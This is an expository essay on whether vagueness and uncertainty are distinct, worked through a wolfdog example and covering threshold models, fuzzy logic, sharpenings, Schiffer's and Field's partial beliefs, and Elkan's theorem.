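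Cheeseman's own model describes a vague category by a prototype and by how much the members tend to differ from it, with no cut-off. An animal's degree of membership is how likely its features would be if it belonged to the category. This is the probability of the features given "dog", whereas the threshold model uses the probability of "dog" given the features. The two can be far apart. Suppose that one dog in 50 and one wolf in 50 has a certain build. The probability of the build is 0.02 for either kind, but the probability that an animal with this build is a dog also depends on how common dogs are. It is 0.5 if there are as many dogs as wolves, and 0.91 if there are ten dogs for every wolf. It makes sense to take those numbers into account when identifying an outline at dusk, but a wolfdog doesn't become more of a dog when the number of dogs increases.

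### A cut-off that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that the cut-off in a threshold model exists, whereas most people who use such models treat it as a convenient fiction. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) summarise his view as saying that vague words have precise boundaries and that vagueness is a lack of knowledge about where they lie. On his view, the way people use the word "dog" fixes its boundary, even though nobody chose that boundary or could work it out from examples of use.

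He also explains why we can't discover the cut-off. Suppose it is at a share of 0.52, and a breeder believes it is. If people had used "dog" slightly differently over the years, the cut-off would have been at 0.521, but the breeder wouldn't have noticed the difference and would still have believed it was 0.52. Her belief is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Studying more wolfdogs wouldn't help her, because she still couldn't detect slight shifts in how millions of people use the word.

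This view is attractive because it keeps every statement true or false, so the ordinary rules of logic still hold, including that the wolfdog is a dog or it isn't. It also explains why the wolfdog's number stays at 0.5 even when we know everything about the animal, since the missing fact is about the word "dog".

Williamson's theory is hard to believe because it requires such a precise cut-off. If two animals' ancestry differed by one part in a million, one could be a dog and the other not, and it's difficult to see what about our use of the word "dog" would put the line between them. Williamson can answer that we shouldn't expect to see it, since many facts depend on others in ways too complicated to trace, but the same answer could be given for any cut-off. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't imply a bell curve for where the cut-off lies. The belief that the cut-off is probably near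 0.5 has to come from somewhere else, most likely from hearing which animals people call dogs.

### Cut-offs that listeners work out

Researchers who study language often use cut-offs without claiming that each word has a single true one. A height of 1.90 metres is tall for a person but not for a building, so the cut-off for "tall" depends on context. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman model the cut-off as an unknown that the listener infers along with the height. In *The Language of Generalization* (2016), Tessler and Goodman apply the same method to general statements such as "Mosquitos carry malaria".

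Their listener starts with beliefs about the quantity and about the cut-off. When she hears the statement, she rules out every combination of the two that would make it false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a breeder on the telephone calls an animal a dog, and the listener had thought its share of dog ancestry was equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. With the cut-off distributed as before, the word is true of these shares with probabilities 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives her new probabilities of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. She has learned something about the animal from a vague word, and a little about the breeder too, because a very high cut-off is now less likely.

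Tessler and Goodman chose general statements because no fixed cut-off works for them. About half of all robins lay eggs and about half are female, but "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" doesn't. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds true although only a tiny fraction of them do. In their model, such a statement is true if the share of the kind with the property exceeds a cut-off, which could be anywhere in the possible range. The listener interprets the statement using knowledge of other kinds of animal. Hearing that robins lay eggs is informative because many kinds never do, but hearing that robins are female isn't, because nearly every kind is half female. Tessler and Goodman compared the model's predictions with people's judgements about categories, habits and causes, and report very close agreement in all three. This is good evidence that a rule with only two truth values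 can produce graded judgements when the cut-off is uncertain.

Kenneweg and colleagues adopt Williamson's view explicitly and model four expressions for past time, "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". Six groups of 100 English speakers rated how well each expression suited an event such as brushing one's teeth, a birthday or a marriage. Each event had seven possible distances in time, which gives 16,800 ratings. The model first converts the elapsed time t into a number between 0.5 and 1, using the same S-shaped curve as the threshold model:

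x = Φ(t / σ)

The value of σ is about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and over four years for a marriage. A second curve, different for each expression, then converts x into the probability that the expression applies. For "recently", this curve is bell-shaped and peaks at x = 0.45. With the fitted values, "recently" has a probability of about 0.85 for a birthday one day ago and about 0.5 for a birthday one month ago, but almost 0 for brushing one's teeth yesterday.

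The ten fitted curves predict the ratings as well as 24 separate curves, one for each pair of expression and event, with an average error of 0.20 in both cases. This supports splitting the meaning into a part for the event and a part for the expression, but it hardly supports Williamson's view. Kenneweg and colleagues converted participants' answers on a scale of agreement to numbers from 0 to 1. A person who chooses the middle of the scale for a birthday a month ago may be unsure where "recently" ends, or may think that the word only half applies. The same ratings could therefore also be read as a membership function in Zadeh's sense.

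### An argument about the word "extinct"

In a long online exchange, AI researchers debated whether uncertainty about meaning is really uncertainty. It began with an essay by Richard Ngo, who objects to the assumption that good reasoning consists of assigning credences to statements that are each either true or false. He thinks many statements are true to a degree. A thing can be more or less "large", and "There's a shop 500 metres from my house" can be roughly true but strictly false. If someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, "Yes, in the cells of the aubergine" is true, but not in the sense that matters. Ngo admits that he can't say what makes a statement true to one degree rather than another. More broadly, he wants people to assess whole models of the world, which can be closer to the truth or further from it without being exactly right. Newton's mechanics, for example,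 is closer than Aristotle's.

John Wentworth replied that these are good problems but that degrees of truth solve none of them. People interpret "large" differently in different contexts, and a truth value of 0.7 leaves out how they arrive at an interpretation, which is the interesting part. The error in "500 metres" is measured in metres, not in degrees of truth. He added that a reasoner who uses probabilities can handle all this by treating the speaker's meaning as one more unknown.

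Ngo thought that this reply assumed a definite meaning for the reasoner to be unsure about. He imagined a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend had never considered whether humanity would count as extinct if people had changed their genes until they were a different species, or if everyone had been uploaded to computers or frozen for later revival. If Ngo raised these possibilities, the friend might have a clear answer to some, no answer to others, and an answer to the rest that depended on how Ngo phrased the question. A probability would need a fact about which possibilities the original sentence included, and there is no such fact.

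Wentworth answered by adding a variable for the sentence's meaning to the reasoner's model. The words, the conversation and the friend's later explanations are evidence about this variable. Mathematically, it can remain uncertain even when the reasoner knows the complete physical state of the friend's brain, or of the world. When another participant asked what would remove the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth said that nothing would.

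He gave the example of a simple model of a gas, in which the particles' velocities follow a normal distribution whose spread depends on the temperature. Someone who knows every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very closely but not exactly, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same velocities. The model contains nothing else to observe, so this uncertainty is permanent. With 100 particles, it would be roughly 8% of the temperature.

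The example proves that probability theory permits uncertainty that no data can remove. It is less clear that the example helps with "extinct". The temperature in the model determines which velocities are likely, and if someone made a second gas at the same temperature, the estimate would prove more or less accurate. Wentworth accepts that a variable in a reasoner's model need not stand for anything in the world. If so, the 0.5 for the wolfdog describes how a particular reasoner is built, and another reasoner with a different variable would not be mistaken.

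Abram Demski defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction. He doubted that vagueness is only a problem of communication, since people don't have perfectly precise concepts in mind to begin with. He also pointed to self-reference, as Kosko had. A third truth value of one half resolves the paradox in "This sentence is false", but "This sentence is either false or half true" then raises the same problem. Jan Łukasiewicz's logic avoids it by allowing every value from 0 to 1, but no sentence in the language can then pick out complete truth exactly. Wentworth broadly agreed that self-reference calls for fuzzy values in some sense, but expected the result to look much like ordinary reasoning with probabilities for Ngo's purposes.

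Demski's account of ordinary words is close to the threshold model. He treats degrees of truth as a ranking, with a cut-off that depends on context. Anyone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald if Sid has less hair, but how little hair counts as bald depends on the conversation. Williamson would disagree only about whether each context has a single correct cut-off.

Looking back on the essay, Ngo wrote that the exchange with Wentworth hadn't changed his mind much. He now thought most formal theories of fuzzy truth were fairly useless, but he insisted that vagueness and uncertainty are different because only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. For example, suppose Wentworth gives "The Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 because "sphere" is vague. By definition, every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. The laws of probability would then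 require him to give the same credence to "Every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which is clearly false because the Earth has mountains.

This argument doesn't seem to work against someone who treats the uncertain meaning consistently. Suppose "sphere" has a loose meaning with probability 0.85 and a strict one with probability 0.15. The Earth is a sphere only on the loose meaning, and the definition about equal distances holds exactly only on the strict one. The conclusion about mountains is false on both, so its probability is 0, as it should be. Ngo expected clever replies of this kind and thought they would miss the central point. He prefers to say that we are uncertain *within* a language, and that vagueness arises when we could switch to a slightly different one.

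### What the probability is about

The difficulty with "extinct" applies to "dog" too. No speaker ever set a cut-off for how much dog ancestry makes an animal a dog. If there is no cut-off, "the probability that the cut-off is at or below 0.5" seems to describe something that doesn't exist. Williamson can reply that usage fixed the cut-off without anyone choosing it, and Wentworth can reply that the variable needn't correspond to anything. Neither reply gives us a way to check whether 0.5 is right.

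A more useful reply is to drop the hidden cut-off and make the probability about speakers. The wolfdog's 0.5 is then the probability that a competent speaker who knows all about the animal would call it a dog. This is an ordinary event, and we can estimate its probability by asking people. Dubois and Prade allow that membership can be interpreted as a probability in this way if each person has a clear-cut meaning for "young" and the fuzziness appears only in the group. Even individuals don't need clear-cut meanings, since one speaker may draw the line in different places on different days, as in the psychologist James Hampton's threshold model. Kathy Laskey, who works on probabilistic reasoning, made a related point in a message to Zadeh, writing that words have whatever meanings their speakers collectively give them.

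This seems to be the best version of the view, but Cheeseman's definition no longer fits it. If we ask a thousand breeders about the wolfdog and 500 call it a dog, we may be uncertain what the next breeder will say, but we aren't uncertain about the animal or about how breeders use the word. The 0.5 is now a known fact about usage, and it depends on whom we ask. Vets might say "dog" more often than breeders do, and neither group would be mistaken about the wolfdog.

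A more serious objection is that the share of speakers who say "dog" can differ from the degree to which they think the animal is one. Suppose every breeder agrees that the wolfdog is exactly half a dog. If they had to answer yes or no, they might all say no, since half a dog isn't a dog, and the probability of a breeder calling it a dog would be 0. Laskey grants that a community is free to adopt a language that follows the rules of fuzzy logic, although she would bet on probability to last longer. In such a community, "half a dog" would be the correct description of the animal, and a probability would only measure how likely someone is to give that description. Whether English speakers already talk this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how they judge two animals together.

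## The view that both quantities belong in one calculation

A calculation that classifies a wolfdog photographed at dusk needs both a probability and a degree of membership for each kind of animal it might be.

Zadeh proposed one in 1968. He called something like "the animal is a dog" a fuzzy event, because no sharp line separates the outcomes that count from those that don't. He defined its probability as the average degree of membership, weighting each possibility x by its probability p(x):

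P(dog) = sum of p(x) × f(x) over all possibilities x

Suppose an animal shelter has a new arrival behind a closed door. Going by past arrivals, there is a 0.7 chance that it is a dog, a 0.2 chance that it is a first-generation wolfdog and a 0.1 chance that it is a wolf. With degrees of membership of 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives

P(dog) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8

For a category with a sharp boundary, every degree is 0 or 1, so the formula gives the ordinary probability. The probability of "not a dog" is 0.2, using 1 − f(x) in place of f(x).

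Out of 1,000 such arrivals, about 700 would be dogs and 200 would be wolfdogs, so the 0.8 is the proportion of dogs only if each wolfdog counts as half, which brings the total to 800. Someone who thinks the wolfdog's 0.5 is the chance that a speaker will call it a dog also gets 0.8, using only the ordinary rules of probability. For her, 0.8 is the chance that the next person to open the door will say "dog". The calculation works under both readings of the 0.5, so its usefulness isn't evidence for either.

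### Different animals with the same average

A wolfdog in full view belongs to the category "dog" to degree 0.5, and since no other degree is possible, its average degree of membership is also 0.5. If a breeder instead tosses a coin and puts a dog behind a door for heads or a wolf for tails, the hidden animal's average degree is again 0.5, although its actual degree is either 1 or 0.

The variance of the degree of membership separates the two cases. It is the average squared distance from the mean:

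variance = sum of p(x) × (f(x) − average)²

For the wolfdog in full view, the variance is 0. For the coin toss, both possible degrees lie 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.25. For the shelter's animal, it is 0.11. If that animal were certain to be either a dog or a wolf, with the same average of 0.8, the variance would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The actual variance is 0.05 lower because the animal might be a wolfdog. Opening the door would reduce the variance to 0, whichever animal is behind it.

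Bezdek's two bottles also have the same average drinkability, 0.91, if every bottle like B is either perfectly drinkable or not drinkable at all. The traveller would need only the average if a drink's value rose in a straight line with its drinkability, but acid is far worse for her than that line would imply. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, the intermediate drink is instead worth less than the average of the two extremes. Someone who wants coffee, and would settle for tea, may not want a drink halfway between them at all. She would choose an even chance of coffee or tea over a certain half-and-half mixture.

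Even together, the average and variance can miss differences that affect a decision. Suppose one animal is equally likely to be a quarter dog or three-quarters dog. Another has a 1 in 8 chance of being a wolf, a 1 in 8 chance of being a dog and a 3 in 4 chance of being half and half. Both have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, but a shelter with no licence to keep wolves could safely accept only the first. In general, we need the whole distribution, which lists each possible degree and its probability. Some classifiers output such a distribution instead of a single score.

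### Credence as expected truth

In 2010 the philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed that a person's credence, or degree of belief, in a statement should equal this average, the statement's expected degree of truth. She gives a probability to each way the world might be, multiplies it by how true the statement would be in that case, and adds up the results. By this calculation, her credence that the shelter's animal is a dog should be 0.8.

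Smith's theory of vagueness explains why truth comes in degrees. *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams, 2011), a review of Smith's book on the subject, says that on Smith's theory "bald" is vague because, whenever two people have very similar amounts of hair, calling one bald is very similar in respect of truth to calling the other bald. A sharp cut-off would violate this, since a single hair could then take a statement from wholly true to wholly false.

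If no borderline cases are possible, every degree of truth is 0 or 1 and Smith's credences are ordinary probabilities. If a person knows all the relevant facts, only one possibility is left and her credence equals the degree of truth. Smith thinks uncertainty and degree of truth must combine into a single number because he understands credence as the strength of a tendency to act as if a statement were true. When a dog, Fido, barks, a person can back away slowly or run off screaming, but she can't do both, whatever mixture of vagueness and ignorance lies behind her belief that Fido is dangerous.

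The fact that she does one thing doesn't show that one number determines what she does. Smith himself says nobody should place an ordinary bet on a borderline statement, because nothing will ever settle it. So a credence of 0.5 in "it is a dog" supports an even-odds bet on the breeder's coin toss but not a bet on the wolfdog. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, generalizes the objection with a case where two rational people have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but decide differently.

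Smith has also considered bets that pay out in proportion to the degree of truth. If a wolfdog is a dog to degree 0.5, a one-pound ticket on "dog" would pay 50 pence, and 50 pence would be a fair price for the ticket. Such bets make the number consistent with betting again, but someone has to announce the degree, and the ticket holder cannot check it.

Another problem with Smith's formula is that it lets people differ over how likely each possibility is, but not over how true the statement would be in each. Suppose two vets look at the same wolfdog and read the same papers, and one is a little more willing to call it a dog. We would naturally say that her credence is higher. But the formula requires both credences to equal the actual degree of truth, since neither vet is missing any facts about the animal.

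The obvious repair is to let the vets be uncertain about the degree as well. If one of them thinks that 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely to be the right degree, her credence is 0.6. According to *Papers*, MacFarlane's annotated list of his publications, "Fuzzy Epistemicism" (2010) presents a related hybrid. It defends having more than two truth values even for someone who accepts a form of Williamson's view that vagueness is ignorance. The repair's arithmetic works, but it requires a true but unknown degree, which is about as hard to believe in as Williamson's hidden cut-off.

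### Degrees from sharpenings

In an influential 1975 article, Kit Fine explained vagueness without a hidden fact. He used sharpenings, which are admissible ways of making a vague word precise. For "dog", suppose the admissible sharpenings put the cut-off at any share of dog ancestry from 0.3 to 0.7. For Fine, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. A Labrador is a dog on every sharpening, but a wolfdog is a dog on only some. "The wolfdog is a dog or it isn't" is still true, because every sharpening puts the animal on one side of the cut-off or the other.

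We can add degrees to this account by measuring the share of sharpenings on which a statement is true. If the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, half of them lie at or below 0.5, so the wolfdog is a dog to degree 0.5. For the shelter's animal, we consider every combination of a kind of animal and a sharpening. The dogs contribute 0.7 and the wolfdogs 0.2 × 0.5, for a total of 0.8 again.

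The arithmetic is the same as in the threshold model, where we are unsure which cut-off is correct. On Fine's account, no cut-off is correct, so there is nothing to be unsure about. The degrees obey the laws of probability because they are shares of a whole, like percentages of a population.

It is less clear how to count the sharpenings. We could describe each animal by its ratio of dog to wolf ancestry instead of its share of dog ancestry. A first-generation wolfdog then has a ratio of 1, and the cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 become cut-offs from about 0.43 to 2.33. If we spread the cut-offs evenly over this new range, only 30% of them lie at or below 1, so the wolfdog is a dog to degree 0.3. Both scales describe ancestry equally well, so the 0.5 depends on a choice of scale that isn't settled by the facts about the animal or the meaning of "dog".

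In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field raises a more basic problem about which sharpenings are admissible. He observes that an admissible sharpening has to include everything the word determinately applies to and leave out everything it determinately doesn't. But sharpenings were meant to explain what "determinately" means, so the explanation is circular. Field doesn't think this makes talk of sharpenings illegitimate, only that the explanation can't stop with them.

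In the 1990s, Edgington introduced "verity", the degree to which a statement is close to clear truth. Verities follow the laws of probability, but she did not obtain them by counting sharpenings. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B has once we decide to count A as true, just as the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A.

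Edgington compares the paradox of the heap to the case of an author who is nearly certain of each statement in her book but reasonably doubts that they are all true. The author's small doubts add up, and Edgington thinks small shortfalls from clear truth add up in the same way in the heap. Kosko explained the paradox similarly. The author's doubts would disappear if she found her mistakes, but no discovery about the heap would remove the shortfalls. If Edgington is right, something can obey the laws of probability without being a belief, so Ngo can't tell vagueness from uncertainty by saying that only uncertainty follows those laws.

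### True, borderline and false

Jonathan Lawry worked on degrees of truth as shares of voters and later replaced the many degrees with three truth values. In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (2014), he gives the example of a witness who tells a court that a suspect is short. If the suspect is clearly tall, the witness could be charged with perjury. But at some heights people would disagree about the word, and nobody would accuse the witness of lying. At those heights "the suspect is short" is borderline, which, as with the wolfdog, doesn't mean "unknown".

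Lawry then puts probabilities on the three values. The lower measure of a statement is the probability that it is true, and the upper measure is the probability that it isn't false. For the shelter's animal they are 0.7 and 0.9. The gap of 0.2 is the probability of a borderline case, and the mid-point is

0.7 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.8

which is Zadeh's average again. The pair of measures also separates the two cases that the average runs together. For the wolfdog in full view, the lower measure is 0 and the upper measure is 1. For the coin toss, both are 0.5.

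The probabilities can cover uncertainty about the meaning of the word as well as about the animal. Suppose a breeder doesn't know how strictly people use "dog". She gives a probability of 0.2 to a usage on which a wolfdog is plainly a dog, 0.2 to one on which it plainly isn't, and 0.6 to one on which it is borderline. The measures for the wolfdog are then 0.2 and 0.8. Lawry says that people deciding what to assert find it useful to behave *as if* there were a correct usage. He doesn't claim that one exists, so his assumption is weaker than Williamson's.

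This scheme does not capture fine distinctions of degree well. If the breeder is certain that two wolfdogs are borderline, both have a mid-point of 0.5, even if one has noticeably more dog in it. A mid-point of 0.6 is possible only if she is unsure about the animal or about how the word is used. Lawry accepts this, and says he is reluctant to call the mid-points "truth degrees" because they measure a person's belief.

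### Two kinds of partial belief

All these calculations produce one number or a pair of numbers, and they treat vagueness and ignorance by the same rules or at least combine them in one formula. In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Stephen Schiffer argued that belief about a borderline case is a different attitude from belief under ignorance. When we don't know how a coin has landed, we think there is a definite answer that we lack. When we consider a borderline case, we feel pulled both ways and don't think the truth lies definitely on one side.

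MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the difference with two coins. If we are about to toss both, we should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and that we half-believe "the first is shiny" and half-believe "the second is old". It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old, so the rule that gave 0.25 for the tosses doesn't seem to apply here.

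Schiffer uses this difference to explain what a borderline case is. Philosophers have seldom tackled that question explicitly, according to Wright (2006) in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. On Schiffer's account, a statement is borderline if someone in ideal conditions for judging it could rationally have the vagueness-related kind of partial belief in it. A person can have both kinds of belief in one statement. Schiffer's basic law is that the degrees of ordinary and vagueness-related belief in a statement and in its negation, four numbers in all, add up to 1.

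For the shelter's animal, the ordinary belief is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.1 for "not a dog". The 0.2 chance of a wolfdog divides equally into vagueness-related beliefs of 0.1 for each. The four numbers add up to 1, and the total of 0.8 for "dog" still separates into 0.7 of ordinary belief and 0.1 of vagueness-related belief.

MacFarlane found the idea compelling but showed that Schiffer's rules for compound statements contradict Schiffer's basic law, which requires the ordinary and vagueness-related beliefs for and against a statement to add up to 1. For example, two unrelated statements about an unseen animal, "it is a dog" and "it is old", might each have 0.3 for and 0.2 against in both kinds of belief. Schiffer multiplies ordinary beliefs, as usual, which gives 0.09 for "it is an old dog" and 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36 for its negation, "it is not a dog or not old". For vagueness-related belief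 he takes the lower number for "and" and the higher for "or", which gives 0.3 for "it is an old dog" and 0.2 for its negation. The four beliefs add up to 0.95 instead of 1.

Schiffer replied by taking the mean of the two vagueness-related beliefs instead of the higher or lower one. MacFarlane, in *Reply to Schiffer*, pointed out that the same example still gives 0.95, since the mean of two equal numbers is that number. The new rule also implies, oddly, that someone who believes one vague statement to degree 0.8 and an unrelated one to degree 0.2 should believe to degree 0.5 that both are true, well above her belief in the second statement alone.

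We can find the missing 0.05 by examining the possible cases. Each of the two statements has a 0.5 chance of being borderline, a 0.3 chance of being definitely true and a 0.2 chance of being definitely false. "It is an old dog" is definitely true with probability 0.09 and definitely false with probability 0.36, which leaves 0.55 for cases such as an animal that is clearly a dog but of borderline age. Schiffer's rules give those cases only 0.5 because they work from the totals and leave out such combinations. A calculation that starts from the joint probabilities of the cases, as Smith's and Lawry's do, can't lose probability this way. The inconsistency is therefore an objection to Schiffer's arithmetic but not to his distinction.

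Schiffer also argued against degrees of truth. If the wolfdog were a dog only to degree 0.5, he thought, it would be plainly wrong to say that "it is a dog" is true, and we should feel no temptation to say so. MacFarlane replies that "true" can apply by degrees, just as "tall" does. "It is true that the wolfdog is a dog" and "it is false that the wolfdog is a dog" would then both have degree 0.5, and it would be right to feel tempted to say each.

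### Beliefs that add up to less than 1

Field agrees with Schiffer that the two kinds of case call for different beliefs, but the beliefs he proposes are nothing like Schiffer's. He starts from the idea that it is misguided even to speculate about whether a borderline statement is true, which is different from being unable to find out. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

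Field proposes that a person's degree of belief in a statement should equal the probability that the statement is *determinately* true. For the wolfdog in full view, belief in "it is a dog" is 0, and so is belief in "it is not a dog". Belief in "it is a dog or it isn't" is still 1, since that is determinately true whatever the animal is. For the coin toss between a dog and a wolf, the two beliefs are 0.5 each, as in ordinary probability. Belief in a statement and belief in its negation add up to 1 minus the probability that the case is borderline.

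| Animal | Average degree | Variance | Lower and upper measures | Field-style belief in "dog" and "not a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfdog in full view | 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Dog or wolf, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shelter's animal | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.1 |

A drawback of Field's proposal is that it cannot represent one borderline case as closer to a dog than another. If two wolfdogs with dog shares of 0.45 and 0.55 are both clearly borderline, they both get 0 and 0, although someone who wanted a dog would have reason to pick the second.

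Ignorance can also produce beliefs that add up to less than 1. Field notes that his beliefs follow the laws of Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, which Shafer developed for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Dubois and Prade use that theory to distinguish a coin we know nothing about from one we have tossed a million times with equal numbers of heads and tails. They assign 0 to both heads and tails for the unknown coin, and 0.5 to each for the tested one. The unknown coin gets the same numbers that Field gives the wolfdog.

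Field considers a similar worry, about people who are too unsure to settle on one probability and have a whole set of them. If we take the lowest probability in the set for each statement, the values for a statement and its negation usually add up to less than 1 as well. He answers that such lowest values don't generally satisfy a law that his own beliefs obey:

belief in (B or C) ≥ belief in B + belief in C − belief in (B and C)

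This reply doesn't help with Dubois and Prade's coin, because their numbers satisfy the law too. We could tell the coin and the wolfdog apart by asking whether there is a definite answer. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can still be certain that it will definitely land heads or definitely land tails, but nobody should be certain that the wolfdog is definitely a dog or definitely not one. But this distinction relies on beliefs about what is definite. Field had hoped that a person could treat a statement as indeterminate without such beliefs, just by having their beliefs in ordinary statements follow Shafer's laws.

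Field's belief in "dog" always equals Lawry's lower measure, and his belief in "not a dog" equals 1 minus Lawry's upper measure, so the two accounts carry the same information about a simple statement. They differ over "the shelter's animal is a dog or it isn't". Field's belief in this statement is 1, but Lawry's lower measure is 0.8, because in the three-valued logic he uses, the whole statement is borderline if the animal is a wolfdog.

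## Do degrees of membership combine like probabilities?

The three main views also differ on compound sentences. A curve of degrees and a curve of probabilities can give the same number for each animal but lead to different numbers for a sentence about two animals.

The standard fuzzy rules work out the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts. If t(A) is the degree to which A is true, then

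t(A and B) = the smaller of t(A) and t(B)

t(A or B) = the larger of t(A) and t(B)

t(not A) = 1 − t(A)

Probabilities follow the same rule as degrees of membership only for "not". For "and", the probabilities of the parts don't determine the probability of the whole. *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics* (Gaines, 1978) shows that the probability of two things both being true is 0 if they exclude each other, the product of their probabilities if they are independent, and the smaller of the two if one implies the other. Suppose half the animals in a shelter are dogs and half the animals wear collars. The minimum rule always gives 0.5 for "dog with a collar", but the chance that a random animal is one is 0.5 if only the dogs wear collars, 0.25 if the staff tossed a coin for each animal to decide whether it got a collar, and 0 if only the other animals wear them.

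### Two animals on one scale

Suppose animal A has 60% dog ancestry and animal B has 40%. With the bell curve used earlier for the unknown cut-off, the threshold model gives a probability of 0.84 that A is a dog and 0.16 that B is. Suppose also that a defender of fuzzy degrees accepts these numbers as degrees of membership.

| Sentence | Threshold model | Multiplication | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
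| A is a dog and B is not | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| B is a dog and A is not | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Both are dogs | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Neither is a dog | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |

In the threshold model, A is a dog and B is not if the cut-off lies between their shares, which has a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. The probability that B is a dog and A is not is 0, because the cut-off can't be both at most 0.4 and above 0.6. Fine's sharpenings also give 0, because every admissible way of drawing the line that counts B as a dog also counts A as one.

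Multiplication treats the two halves of the sentence as independent, as if each animal had its own cut-off. That is correct if two breeders who have never met judge one animal each. A lenient breeder might judge B and a strict one A, and the chance that B passes and A fails is 0.03. If the same breeder judges both animals by ancestry at one sitting, with the same cut-off, that chance is 0 again.

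Taking the minimum gives "B is a dog and A is not" a degree of 0.16, although B has less than A of the only feature that determines membership. A defender of degrees can answer that each half of the sentence is slightly true, because B is a dog to a small degree and A falls short of being one by the same small degree. The sentence would be absurd if it meant that B falls inside some line and A outside it, but on this view there is no line. The total of 1.32 isn't a problem on this view either, since degrees don't have to add up to 1.

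The defender can also use "if" to express the ranking of the animals. Gaines values "if x then y" at 1 − t(x) + t(x and y). With the minimum for "and", "if B is a dog, so is A" comes to 1 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 1, so it is completely true that A has the better claim. But most people would take "B is a dog and A is not" as a flat denial of that sentence, and it's odd for the denial to be partly true when the sentence is completely true.

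Changing the rule for "and" helps with only some of the sentences. Łukasiewicz's rule adds the two degrees, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. It gives 0.68 and 0 for the first two sentences, as the threshold model does, but it also gives 0 for "both are dogs", where the threshold model gives 0.16. Each fixed rule suits one kind of relation between the parts of a sentence, and the sentences in the table involve more than one kind.

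The answer of 0 depends on ancestry alone deciding whether an animal is a dog. If B comes when called and A howls, a speaker who goes by behaviour could well call B a dog and not A. But where a single scale decides, 0 seems right and 0.16 seems wrong. This counts against the minimum rule rather than against degrees as such, since Edgington's verities are also degrees, and they can give 0 here because they follow the laws of probability.

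### Elkan's theorem

The best-known attack on the fuzzy rules is a short proof in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993). Elkan, a computer scientist, claimed that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic allows only two truth values. The magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version under the same title (Elkan, 1994), with more than a dozen replies, several of them angry.

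Elkan takes the three rules for "and", "or" and "not" and adds a fourth, that logically equivalent sentences have the same degree of truth. He then picks two sentences that ordinary logic treats as equivalent, because both are ways of saying "if A then B":

not (A and not B)

B, or else neither A nor B

Let A be "the wolf is a dog", with degree 0, and let B be "the wolfdog is a dog", with degree 0.5. The first sentence has degree 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1. The second has degree max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. The fourth rule requires these to be equal, so the rules don't allow both a wolf at 0 and a wolfdog at 0.5. By the theorem, if the equivalence holds, any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. Some statements are plainly false and have degree 0, so every other statement must have degree 0 or 1.

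The theorem depends almost entirely on the fourth rule. In one of the printed replies, Dubois, Prade and Smets say that no author in the fuzzy-set literature has seriously proposed the rule in so strong a form. In another, Klir and Yuan object that the proof uses eight equivalences while the theorem mentions only one. This is a small gap if the equivalence is meant to hold for every pair of statements, because the other seven then follow by swapping or negating A and B. Klir and Yuan also point out a much quicker route to the same collapse. If "A or not A" must always be completely true, the larger of t(A) and 1 − t(A) must be 1, so t(A) is 0 or 1.

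In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) give considerably simpler proofs of Elkan's results and use them to argue that his claims about fuzzy logic are unwarranted. They seem to be right. Accepting all of classical logic would rule out half-dogs, but that won't trouble someone who thinks the wolfdog is half a dog, because they already deny that "it is a dog or it isn't" is completely true.

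The theorem does show that using degrees means giving up some of ordinary logic's equivalences. Elkan points out that giving up the principle that every statement is true or its negation is isn't enough, because intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, rejects that principle and still leads to the collapse. Keeping only the equivalences that the three rules produce avoids the collapse, but Elkan thinks too little reasoning remains. Dubois, Prade and Smets answer that a useful amount does. For example, ordinary logic lets us infer "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". R. C. T. Lee proved in 1972 that if both premises are true to a degree above 0.5, the degree of the conclusion lies between theirs.

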